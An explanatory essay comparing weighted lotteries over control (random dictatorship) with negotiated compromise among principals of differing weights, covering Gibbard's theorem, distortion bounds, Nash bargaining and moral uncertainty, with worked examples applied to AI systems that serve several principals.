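# Lotteries over control versus negotiated compromise

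## What is being compared when control is drawn by lot or settled by compromise?

People with different values often have to share a single source of power. A country has one government at a time, a foundation has one budget, and a person who is unsure which moral theory is right can still take only one action. If the parties cannot agree on how to use that power, they can draw lots for it, with each party's chance proportional to its claim, or look for a policy they all prefer to the draw. A *lottery over control* is a random draw, with stated chances, that gives one party full control. A *compromise* is an option that is usually nobody's favourite but is acceptable to several or all of the parties. Economists have compared the two in the theory of voting and bargaining, and philosophers have extended the comparison to moral uncertainty. The choice now also matters in practice for AI systems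 that act for many people at once.

### One agent, several principals

A *principal* is a person, group or value system on whose behalf a shared decision or an AI system acts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine individuals, companies or states that jointly build or buy an agent, such as a robot or web-based AI system, and ask how far the agent should favour each of them. A smaller version of this question already arises in office software. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a chief executive who tells a shared AI assistant to halt work on a new model while an engineer tells it to continue. They tested 26 language models on tasks with several users and found that even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when the users' aims conflicted.

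Those conflicts had a right answer, because the test fixed in advance who outranked whom. Yang and colleagues left for later research the general problem of how to weigh users' preferences against one another. There, each principal has a *weight*, the share of influence it is due. This might be its share of the population or, if the principals are moral theories in one person's mind, the person's credence (degree of belief) in each theory.

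In a lottery, a principal's weight is its chance of winning. In Yang and colleagues' formula for a shared agent, the weight multiplies the principal's utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted total. Adding utilities requires a common scale on which one principal's gain can offset another's loss, and there may be no agreed way to build one, especially between moral theories. A lottery doesn't need such a scale, because it is enough to know what each principal likes best.

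### Judging a gamble before and after

Comparing a draw with a certain outcome requires a value for the draw. The usual measure is *expected utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a principal's favourite outcome has utility 1 and her worst has utility 0. A 70% chance of her favourite, with the worst otherwise, then has an expected utility of 0.7. Saying that an option is worth 0.7 to her means that she would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking that draw. The scale applies only to her, and it does not imply that her 0.7 is as large a benefit as someone else's.

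Expected utility judges an option *ex ante*, by the results each party can expect before the draw. An *ex post* judgement looks at what each party got after the draw. The two can disagree, as an example from Critch and Russell shows. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot tossed a fair coin for the whole cake, each would have an expected utility of 15, so ex ante both prefer to split it. One option *Pareto dominates* another when it is at least as good for every principal and better for at least one, so ex ante the split Pareto dominates the toss. Ex post, the split dominates neither result of the toss, because the winner gets 30 instead of 20.

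Critch and Russell then suppose that Alice is 90% sure the cake, which nobody has seen yet, is red, while Bob is 90% sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this rule to the certain 20. A coin toss could not produce this result, because the extra value comes entirely from their disagreement about the odds, and at most one of them can be right about them. From here on, a lottery over control means one in which everyone knows and accepts the chances, which leaves no room for such bets.

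### Three principals and one compromise

Suppose three principals, P, Q and R, share one AI system, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Each values its own favourite policy for the system at 1 and the other two principals' favourites at 0. A fourth policy, C, is worth 0.7 to P and 0.6 to each of Q and R.

| | Value to P | Value to Q | Value to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's favourite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q's favourite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
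| R's favourite | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Draw with chances 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last row follows from the definition of expected utility. P has a 50% chance of getting 1 and a 50% chance of getting 0, so its expected utility is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for Q and 0.2 for R. All three expect to do better with C, so C Pareto dominates the draw ex ante. R, the smallest principal, has the most to gain, since C is worth three times as much to it as its place in the draw.

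The draw in this example is *random dictatorship*, which picks one principal, with probability equal to its weight, and carries out that principal's favourite option. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) states the rule for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, as drawing one individual and deploying that individual's ideal. C exposes a known weakness of this rule. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023), which uses random dictatorship as a benchmark for another procedure, notes that the rule does badly where a clear compromise exists, because it imposes the choice of whoever wins the draw.

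That weakness is visible only before the draw, when P still faces an even chance of ending with nothing. Suppose P has won. It now has 1 and would lose 0.3 by switching to C, so no change would suit everybody. The same holds if Q or R wins, except that the winner would lose 0.4. Someone who inspected only the results of such draws would therefore never find one that all three wanted to undo.

### What the compromise replaces

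If the alternative to compromise is instead plurality voting, each principal casts its weight for one option and the option with the most votes wins. If all three vote for their favourites, P's policy wins with 50%. P then gets 1, more than the 0.7 it would get from C, so it has no reason to compromise. Q and R can pool their votes behind C, but that only ties C with P's favourite at 50% each. If a coin then broke the tie, P would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, still better than agreeing to C. With slightly more weight, P could ignore the other two. Newberry and Ord (2021) observe in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that plurality voting amounts to dictatorship by the majority once one group holds more than half of the votes.

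C is the same policy in both cases, but P gains 0.2 from it compared with the draw and gives up 0.3 compared with the vote.

A third alternative is an open contest. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI system that would let its owner dictate the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each. A deal that kept the large animals and the variety of species, but removed the creatures the ecologists care about least, might give each side a guaranteed value of 60.

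Tomasik also gives a general condition: sides will accept such a deal only if it is worth at least as much to them as their chance of winning. This is easy to check for P, Q and R because their utilities already run from 0 to 1. P will accept C if its chance of winning the contest is below 70%, and Q and R will accept if theirs are below 60%. If P builds up an 80% chance of winning, it will reject the deal, regardless of its 50% weight.

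A weighted draw sets each principal's chance of control by the say it is due, whereas a race sets it by strength. Tomasik accepts that real bargains will follow strength, and grants that this conflicts with the common view that everyone deserves an equal say. So the finding that everyone prefers C to a weighted draw matters in practice only if the draw is what would otherwise happen, or if the parties at least agree to treat it as the fair starting point.

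Bargaining theorists call the result of failing to agree the *disagreement point*. When people or states bargain, this point is a matter of fact, though often a disputed one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that there is no such fact for moral theories in one person's head, because the theories do not literally negotiate. Someone has to choose the disagreement point, and the paper lists several candidates. One is the "random dictator point", the set of expected values that a weighted draw would produce, which in the example is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Another gives every theory the worst result it could get from the available options. A third is independent of the options' values, such as whatever would follow from doing nothing.

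The choice of what happens if the principals fail to agree shifts bargaining power. If they go to a weighted draw, P can turn down any deal worth less than 0.5 to it, because it would expect 0.5 from the draw. If the AI system instead stays switched off and all three principals get 0, P loses that advantage and would do better to accept even a deal worth 0.1.

### Lotteries over dictators and lotteries over compromises

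Negotiated compromise can involve chance, just as a lottery over control does. Random dictatorship picks a principal by lot and follows that principal's own favourite, with no bargaining beforehand. Newberry and Ord distinguish this from *proportional chances voting*, in which principals bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They concede that the two are mathematically similar, since proportional chances voting could be run by drawing one ballot at random. The difference is that ballots cast after bargaining can name a compromise instead of each principal's favourite. If P, Q and R have agreed to vote for C, every ballot names C, so C is certain to win.

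If only some parties agree to a compromise, a lottery still decides the outcome, with the compromise as one of the options. Suppose Q and R vote for C while P holds out for its favourite. C and P's favourite then each have a 50% chance of winning, and the expected values are 0.85 for P and 0.3 each for Q and R. R gains a little over random dictatorship, Q gains nothing, and P does better than if it had joined the deal. Q and R therefore have good reason to make their votes for C conditional on P's.

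The bargain may also contain a lottery from the start. P might say that C is not quite generous enough and ask for a 20% chance of its own favourite, with C otherwise. P would then expect 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, and Q and R would expect 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 each. All three still do better than under the plain weighted draw. A small lottery lets them adjust the terms when no available policy is slightly better for P than C. Nash (1950) allowed for this in *The Bargaining Problem*, where a fair bargain between two people might be an agreement to use "a probability method" to decide which of them gains.

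Bargaining can give the same result as random dictatorship when there is no compromise option, but it gives a different one when a good compromise is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt first examine two moral theories that face only two options, with each theory preferring a different one. They apply a weighted form of Nash's solution, which raises each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of that theory's weight, then picks the option or mixture of options with the largest product. If disagreement would leave each theory with its worst result, the solution is a lottery in which each theory's chance of getting its preferred option equals its weight, exactly as under random dictatorship. They then consider a case with a third option, worth 0.7 to both theories, alongside two extremes worth 1 to one theory and 0 to the other. For any weights between 30% and 70%, the solution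 is to take the middle option for certain instead of holding a lottery.

A lottery that follows bargaining can still end badly. Newberry and Ord admit that proportional chances voting may look less attractive after the draw if an option that almost everyone rejected wins. Under random dictatorship, R's favourite wins one time in five, although principals with 80% of the weight value it at 0. After bargaining, the chance of such a result is only the share of ballots that still name such an option.

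### When there is only one draw

Frequent draws over small matters are less likely to leave a participant with nothing than a single draw for everything. If P, Q and R held a separate draw for each of ten unrelated decisions, R would have about an 11% chance of losing all ten. In a single draw, it would have an 80% chance of getting nothing.

Tomasik's race is of the second kind, since the winner could impose its values on everything a civilisation from Earth might reach, and a principal that lost would have no later round in which to recover. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future is likely to be, treats early lock-in (decisions that later generations cannot reverse) and the concentration of power in a few hands as two of the main obstacles to a very good outcome.

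A bad agreement also does more harm if it is permanent. Forethought expects that very advanced AI could make contracts practically unbreakable. This would remove one old reason for refusing to trade, the fear that the other side will cheat, but it would also hold the parties to terms they had misjudged. Collective decisions don't necessarily protect everyone either. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it hardly cares about but a minority values highly. Q and R are in that position under plurality voting, where P's favourite wins and they each get 0.

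## How does random dictatorship work, and what does it cost?

Random dictatorship is simple to run. Each principal writes down its favourite option, and an organiser puts five ballots for P, three for Q and two for R in a hat, matching their weights. Someone draws one ballot, and the option on it becomes the decision, regardless of the other nine. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives the version with one ballot per voter as an example of a system that no voter can manipulate, but calls it unattractive.

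The organiser could even draw a name first and then ask only that voter. In *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2018) value this for decisions such as a city budget, where there are too many options for anyone to rank.

### Why nobody gains by lying

R's vote decides the outcome in two draws out of ten and has no effect in the other eight, so R should name what it most wants. Naming C instead would cut the value of R's vote from 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. R doesn't need to guess how P and Q will vote, because nothing they write changes this calculation.

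Suppose the principals instead use a score vote, in which each scores every option from 0 to 1, the organiser multiplies the scores by the weights, and the option with the highest total wins. Suppose also that there is a second compromise, D, worth 0.5 to P, 0.5 to Q and 0.9 to R.

| Option | Total if all are honest | Total if R exaggerates | Total if P exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's favourite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
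| Q's favourite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| R's favourite | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

With honest scores, C wins and R gets 0.6. If R instead gives D a 1 and C a 0, D wins and R gets 0.9. If P scores its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, that option wins and P gets a utility of 1 instead of 0.7. Because P has half the weight, this always secures it at least a tie. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) conclude in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that score voting in general is very efficient when voters are honest but turns into majority rule when they vote strategically.

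### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard proved that random dictatorship is almost the only rule available to anyone who insists on truthful voting. The theorem covers systems in which each voter ranks all the options, without ties, and the rankings together determine each option's chance of winning. Such a system is *strategyproof* if no voter can raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever her utilities are and whatever the others submit.

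When there are at least three options, which voters may rank in any order, the only strategyproof systems that are efficient ex post are random dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the dictator. Efficient ex post means that an option has no chance of winning if everyone ranks some other option above it. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. The chances can be unequal, which allows for weights like those of P, Q and R. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) point out in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that the chances must be equal if the system has to treat all voters alike.

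The proof starts with a voter who moves y from just below x to just above it in her ranking. In a strategyproof system, this swap can only shift some chance of winning from x to y. If it changed the chances of a third option or made y less likely to win, a voter with suitable utilities could gain from a false ranking. Gibbard then shows that the size of the shift is the sum of one part that depends only on that voter's own ranking and another that depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. So every strategyproof system is equivalent to a lottery over simpler systems, each of which either uses a single voter's ballot or limits the outcome to a fixed pair of options. For example, a majority vote between two options drawn at random is a lottery over systems that use fixed pairs.

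Efficiency then removes the fixed pairs, because everyone might prefer a third option to both members of a pair. It also requires a single-ballot system to choose the top option on that ballot. Suppose the ballot ranks x above y. If all the other voters agreed, efficiency would rule out y. But their ballots have no effect, so the system must rule out y even when they disagree. The same argument rules out every option except the ballot's top one.

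Relaxing the conditions a little doesn't help much. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) requires truthfulness only for some kinds of voters. If these include voters who are almost indifferent between their first and second choices, no efficient rule can be much more decisive than a draw with equal chances. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) weakens efficiency instead and also finds no particularly appealing rules.

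Even when voters report utilities, which unlike rankings show how strongly they feel, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that respects a weak form of unanimity, roughly that an option wins if everyone likes it best. Aanund Hylland showed this in an unpublished 1980 paper, and Bhaskar, Peters and Sen give a new proof in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. The score vote illustrates the difficulty with using reported utilities, because once R's figure for C can affect the result, R may have a reason to misstate it.

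Random dictatorship needs another rule when the winner of the draw likes two options equally. The usual one is *random serial dictatorship*, which draws the voters in a random order and lets each narrow down the options left by the earlier voters. It is strategyproof but can be inefficient. Brandl and colleagues describe a case with four voters and four options in which it gives two options a 5/12 chance each and the other two 1/12 each, although all four voters would prefer an even chance between the first two. They proved that with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to ties can be both efficient and strategyproof while treating all voters and all options alike.

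### Power for minorities, and no common scale

Besides being strategyproof, random dictatorship gives every minority a chance of deciding. Under majority rule, even a large minority can have no influence. Heitzig and Simmons cite the polarised US Senate of 2020, where the Democrats had zero voting power by two standard measures. Under random dictatorship, a group with 49% of the ballots has a 49% chance of deciding, and the other 51% cannot reduce that chance by coordinating their votes.

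Random dictatorship doesn't need a common scale of utility, so inflated claims don't affect it. If R claimed its favourite was worth 1,000 instead of 1, its chance of winning would still be 20%.

### Losing every second choice

All three principals rank C second and prefer it to the random draw, but C cannot win because each ballot names only a favourite.

Gibbard shows that some losses of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose that one voter, who has a chance *a* of being drawn, likes x best, while everyone else likes z best. Give each voter's favourite a utility of 1 and the other side's favourite a utility of 0. The draw is then worth *a* to the first voter and 1 − *a* to each of the others. An option y could be worth more than this to every voter, so that everyone would prefer it to the draw. Such utilities are possible whenever at least two voters have some chance of being drawn. A strategyproof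 rule based on rankings can therefore rule out all such cases only by making one voter the permanent dictator.

Rankings alone would not reveal the loss. If C were worth only 0.1 to each principal, their rankings would be the same, and all three would be right to prefer the draw. Brandl and colleagues note that when rankings have no ties, no other lottery is better than the draw for everyone under all the utilities that fit those rankings. To show that C is better, someone must learn how much the principals value it, and Hylland's theorem limits how far a rule can use their answers without giving them a reason to lie.

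### Measuring the loss in the worst case

C's weighted utilities add up to 0.65. The draw's expected total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38, so C, the best option, is about 1.7 times as good. Computer scientists define a rule's *distortion* as this ratio, the highest total welfare any option offers divided by the expected total under the rule, in the worst case over all utilities the voters might have. Adding up utilities requires the comparisons between people that the rule itself avoids, so every result depends on an assumption about how each person's utilities are scaled.

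The *utilitarian* setting assumes that each voter's utilities are never negative and add up to 1. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, report that with *m* options, the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to *m*√*m*. The distortion of the best rule that uses chance grows in proportion to √*m*, and that of plurality voting grows in proportion to *m*², the slowest growth possible without chance. With 100 options, these expressions equal 1,000, 10 and 10,000, but the actual distortions also depend on constant multipliers that the results don't specify. In the worst case, random dictatorship therefore does better than plurality but far worse than the best lottery.

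The result is much more favourable in the *metric* setting, where voters and options are points in a space and a voter's distance from an option measures how bad it is for her. Distortion then compares total distances instead of total welfare. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, proved that random dictatorship has a distortion of at most 3 − 2/*n* with *n* voters, however many options there are.

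If Ann's ballot is drawn and she is at distance *d* from the best option, meaning the one with the lowest total distance, then her favourite is also at most *d* from her, so the two options are at most 2*d* apart. Any other voter is therefore at most 2*d* further from the winner than from the best option. Averaging over all the voters who might be drawn gives a total distance of at most three times the minimum. Ann herself is no further from the winner than from the best option, which lowers the bound to 3 − 2/*n* times the minimum.

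No rule without chance can guarantee a distortion below 3, but other lotteries can. In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) found one with a distortion of at most 2.1248, close to the proven lower limit of 2.11264 for any rule. But Fain and colleagues note that every truthful rule has a distortion of at least 3 in the worst case, so lotteries that guarantee a lower distortion cannot be truthful. In *Distortion in Online Voting*, Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) showed that random dictatorship also keeps its guarantee when options appear one at a time and every rejection is final.

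These results assume that people rank options without mistakes, but the *Plackett-Luce* model allows for mistakes. In this model, a voter picks each option as her first choice with a probability proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is its utility to her, between 0 and 1, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A version for pairs of options is standard in training language models on human preferences. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved that, for *m* options, the distortion of random dictatorship is at most *m*e^β and at least a value that approaches *m* − 1 as mistakes become rare. By contrast, they found an upper limit of roughly β, whatever the number of options, for two rules that use whole rankings: Copeland, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, and Borda, which gives points for each place in a ranking.

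Their worst case is a larger version of the example with C. Suppose there are 100 equal factions, each with its own favourite worth 1 to its members and 0 to everyone else, and one further option worth 0.5 to everybody. The shared option gives an average utility of 0.5, whereas a draw among the favourites gives 0.01, a ratio of 50. If β is 20, a voter names the shared option by mistake only about once in 22,000 ballots, so mistakes barely raise the average utility. For Copeland and Borda the ratio could not exceed about 20, even with a million options. But neither rule is strategyproof, so this guarantee depends on voters ranking the options sincerely, apart from random mistakes.

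The metric result also weakens when voters make mistakes. In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024), the upper bound for random dictatorship rises with the number of options instead of staying at 3.

Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions and measured each voter's satisfaction on a scale from 0% for her least preferred option to 100% for her favourite. Average satisfaction was 57% under random dictatorship and about 67% under several common majoritarian methods. They also propose lotteries that let voters transfer their share of the winning probability to a compromise option.

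### A 1% chance of disaster

Averages and ratios can hide a small chance of something terrible. Suppose 100 principals have equal weights, and 99 of them want X, which is worth 1 to each of them. The last principal values X at 0 and prefers E, which is worth 1 to it and −1,000 to each of the others. The draw gives each of the 99 an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01. If making no decision is worth 0 to them, they would prefer that to the draw.

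Holding many draws makes things worse if E is irreversible. Over 100 draws, E has a 63% chance of coming up at least once.

The metric guarantee is little reassurance here. If 99 voters are at X and one is at E, 1,000 units away, the voters' total distance from the outcome is 1,000 when X wins and 99,000 when E wins. The draw gives an average total of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 99,000 = 1,980, less than twice the minimum. The ratio is low because the lone voter has as much at stake as each of the others. If that voter lost only 1 when X won and nothing when E won, the voters' losses could not be distances in any space, and the guarantee would not apply.

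Even where the guarantee holds, the average is a poor measure of risk. Fain and colleagues therefore also average the squared ratio, which gives extreme results more weight. With the voters at X and E, this average is about 99. They show that in the worst case it grows at least in proportion to the number of options, both under random dictatorship and under any other rule that uses only a fixed number of top choices per voter.

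Their remedy, called Random Referee, draws two voters to propose their favourites and a third to choose between the two proposals. E then wins only if the lone voter is drawn for at least two of the three roles, a chance of about 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. The average squared ratio is at most 21 in any metric case. Unlike under random dictatorship, Gibbard's theorem implies that voters can sometimes gain by lying, for instance by proposing a moderate option that the referee is more likely to accept.

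A simpler reply is to keep options like E off the menu. Heitzig and Simmons assume this has already been done, so every option respects the budget, the law and basic rights. Truthful voting remains optimal as long as the votes don't affect which options are on the menu. But whoever draws up the menu can also leave out a minority's harmless favourite. People may easily agree to exclude an option as bad as E, but agreeing on limits is harder for Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists, since each side might call the other's favourite a catastrophe.

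Vetoes would let the principals set the limits themselves. Cai and colleagues describe *Plurality Veto*, a rule that doesn't use chance. Each option starts with one point per first-choice vote, and voters take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. E would lose its only point as soon as one of the 99 took a turn. But C would start with no points, so this rule would not choose the compromise either.

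Another possibility is to keep the draw but let a large majority ban options beforehand. Suppose principals with 80% of the weight can ban an option, and a ballot for a banned option counts for its owner's next choice. P and Q could then ban R's favourite, which is worth 0 to them but does them no special harm. R's two ballots would go to C. P's expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 and Q's from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, while R's would fall from 0.2 to 0.12. A 99% threshold would protect R, but it would also protect a 2% faction whose favourite was as bad for everyone else as E.

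## When does everyone prefer a compromise to a lottery?

P, Q and R all prefer C to the draw because the example assigns C high values. Real options like C arise mainly in two ways. A principal may value each extra unit of a resource less than the one before, which makes a certain share worth more to it than a chance of getting everything. Or the principals may care about different things, so each can give up what matters little to it.

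### A certain share or a chance of everything

Suppose P, Q and R all want the same divisible supply of computing power, and each cares only about how much it gets. They could take guaranteed shares equal to their weights instead of drawing lots for all of it. P would then get half for certain instead of a 50% chance of the whole.

A utility function is *concave* if each extra unit adds less value than the one before. By a theorem called Jensen's inequality, a concave function gives an average amount at least as much utility as the average of the separate utilities. Let *u*(0) = 0 be the utility of having nothing and *u*(1) = 1 the utility of having everything. For a principal with weight *w*, the inequality becomes

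*u*(*w*) ≥ *w* × *u*(1) + (1 − *w*) × *u*(0) = *w*.

The left side is the value of a guaranteed share *w*, and the right side is the value of the draw. If utility is linear, so every unit adds the same amount, the two sides are equal and the principal is indifferent. If each unit adds more than the one before, the inequality reverses and the principal prefers the draw.

A square root is a simple example of a concave function:

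| With square-root utility | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a certain share equal to the weight | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Value of the draw | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Certain share worth as much as the draw | 25% | 9% | 4% |

The last row shows that the three principals together would accept 38% of the computing power in place of the lottery, which leaves 62% for them to share as gains from a deal.

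Not every party needs concave utility for all of them to prefer a compromise. If P's utility were linear, P would insist on at least 50%, but Q and R would still settle for 9% and 4%, leaving 37% to divide. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where the company hardly minds a risk that worries the customer, so both gain when the customer pays the company to take it on.

Dividing a resource works best when each principal does not care what the others do with their shares. An animal welfarist who controlled half the world's wild land would still object to the suffering in the other half.

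### Caring about different things

In Tomasik's race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, a deal was worth 60 to each side, compared with an expected 50 from a lottery, although both sides care about the same animals. The welfarists get their 60 by removing 60% of the suffering wild animals. If they picked those animals at random, the ecologists might keep only 40% of what they value, and the two sides' utilities would add up to 100, as they do in the lottery. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists can also get 60, but this depends on removing the animals they would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on.

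No deal could be better than the lottery for both sides if the welfarists' desire to remove each animal were exactly proportional to the ecologists' desire to keep it. Any concession would then hurt one side as much as it helped the other.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar trade between moral theories. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has 50% credence in a utilitarian theory on which the donation matters far more than the killing, and 50% in a common-sense theory on which the killing matters far more. The pair of choices that each theory ranks highest is worth 10 on that theory and −10 on the other. Letting two die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk is worth 9 on both theories, whereas a fair lottery between the two top-ranked pairs has an expected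 value of 0 on each.

This gain exists only if Jenny considers the two choices together. Each choice on its own has just two options, and the theories disagree about which is better, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining method recommends tossing a fair coin. Two separate tosses would again give each theory an expected value of 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a problem for their method, because nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once.

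Principals with different favourites may also share a lesser concern. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy and care mostly about private uses of it, but also care somewhat about goods that all of them value. Suppose they instead drew lots for everything, and the winner spent it all on private uses. If winning were worth 1 to each person and losing were worth 0, each person's expected utility would be one in a million. If spending everything on a shared good were worth even 0.001 to each of them, agreeing to do that would give everyone a thousand times the expected utility of the lottery.

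### A graph of the possible results

A graph can show the options, with the animal welfarists' utility on the horizontal axis and the ecologists' on the vertical axis. Victory for the welfarists is the point (100, 0), and victory for the ecologists is (0, 100). The straight line between these points contains every lottery between the two victories, with the fair draw at (50, 50). Tomasik expects the best compromises to form a curve that bulges above this line whenever the two sides' values are not exact opposites.

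With three principals, the line becomes a triangle with one principal's favourite at each corner, and the draw is a weighted average of the corners. If the principals may use lotteries, they can achieve any average of achievable points.

At least one achievable point is at least as good as the draw for every principal, because the draw itself qualifies. Of the points that qualify, the one with the highest total utility is efficient, because any achievable point that Pareto dominated it would also be at least as good as the draw for everyone and would have a higher total. So there is always an efficient result that is at least as good as the draw for every principal, although sometimes it is the draw itself.

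When each principal values the others' favourites at 0, an option lets all of them do strictly better if and only if its unweighted utilities sum to more than 1. C's sum is well above that, at 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.9.

An option worth only 0.4 to each principal also passes, with a sum of 1.2, although P would prefer the draw, which is worth 0.5 to it. The principals can combine this option with a lottery that favours P. If the option has a 50% chance and the favourites of P, Q and R have chances of 33%, 13% and 4%, the expected utilities are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.24, and all three gain a little over the draw. If no option has a sum above 1, the draw already has the highest possible total, so no principal can gain without another losing.

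### When there is nothing to gain

No compromise is better for everyone than a lottery when the principals' aims are directly opposed and their utilities are linear. Tomasik's example is a contest between a paperclip maximiser with a two-thirds chance of winning and a staple maximiser with a one-third chance. Each values a guaranteed share of the resources exactly as much as the same percentage chance of getting them all. If their aims overlapped even slightly, both could gain from a compromise. For example, if staples could hold paperclips, the staple maximiser could offer to include some in return for more than a third of the resources.

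Concave utility doesn't make a compromise better than a lottery if the principals can't divide the prize. Suppose P, Q and R must fill a single post, and each cares only about appointing its own candidate. Their utilities then sum to exactly 1 under each appointment, so no appointment is better for all three than the lottery.

A compromise can also be worse than a lottery. Suppose two principals with equal weights can choose either side's favourite, worth 1 to that side and 0 to the other, or a compromise worth 0.4 to both. If they apply Nash's solution to these three options alone, with 0 as the value of disagreement, they pick the compromise, because the product of their values is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the compromise and 1 × 0 = 0 for either favourite. A coin toss between the favourites would give each of them an expected 0.5. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) proposes as a condition of rationality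 that randomising should never bring a benefit. Nash's solution can violate this condition only when lotteries are not among the options.

### Midpoint domination

Bargaining theorists use a requirement called *midpoint domination*. A bargaining solution satisfies it if every player gets at least their expected payoff from a draw that gives each player an equal chance to dictate the result. In *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, de Clippel (2004) considers this draw a natural reference point for players with equal bargaining power, and inefficiency its only fault.

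De Clippel also proved that, under mild technical assumptions, Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies midpoint domination and one further condition. This condition requires the agreement to stay the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it.

Midpoint domination alone doesn't determine how to share the gain. In *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) give an example in which Ann and Bob must divide a chocolate cake and a peanut butter cake. Ann likes both equally, while Bob is allergic to peanuts and values only the chocolate cake. Each would get a utility of 1 from having both cakes. Three well-known bargaining solutions all give Ann the peanut butter cake but divide the chocolate cake differently.

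| | Bob's part of the chocolate cake | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for both cakes | all or nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash | all | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | two thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Perles–Maschler | half | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Nash's solution gives the whole gain to Bob, and the Perles–Maschler solution gives it all to Ann. A newer solution, in *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025), gives each player the value of the equal-chance draw and then divides what remains equally, so each gets two thirds here. Gul and Pesendorfer count any efficient division between two players as equitable if it satisfies midpoint domination.

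### A guarantee for unequal weights

Midpoint domination assumes that each principal has an equal chance of control. For principals with different weights, the corresponding guarantee is that each gets at least its weight times the utility of its favourite option. Maximising the weighted Nash product provides this guarantee if each principal's utility scale starts at 0 and lotteries are allowed.

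Maximising that product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of logarithms, *w*₁ log *u*₁ + … + *w*ₙ log *u*ₙ. Let *u*₁\*, …, *u*ₙ\* be the utilities at the maximum. Now suppose the principals give a small probability ε to some other result, with utilities *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ. Each utility changes by ε(*v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ\*). A small change in a number changes its logarithm by about that change divided by the number, so the weighted sum changes by about ε times

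*w*₁(*v*₁ − *u*₁\*)/*u*₁\* + … + *w*ₙ(*v*ₙ − *u*ₙ\*)/*u*ₙ\*.

At a maximum, this cannot be positive. Since the weights add up to 1, it follows that

*w*₁*v*₁/*u*₁\* + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ/*u*ₙ\* ≤ 1.

Let the other result be principal *i*'s favourite, which is worth *M*ᵢ to it. No term in the sum is negative, so *i*'s own term, *w*ᵢ*M*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ\*, is at most 1. Therefore *u*ᵢ\* ≥ *w*ᵢ*M*ᵢ, which is the guarantee.

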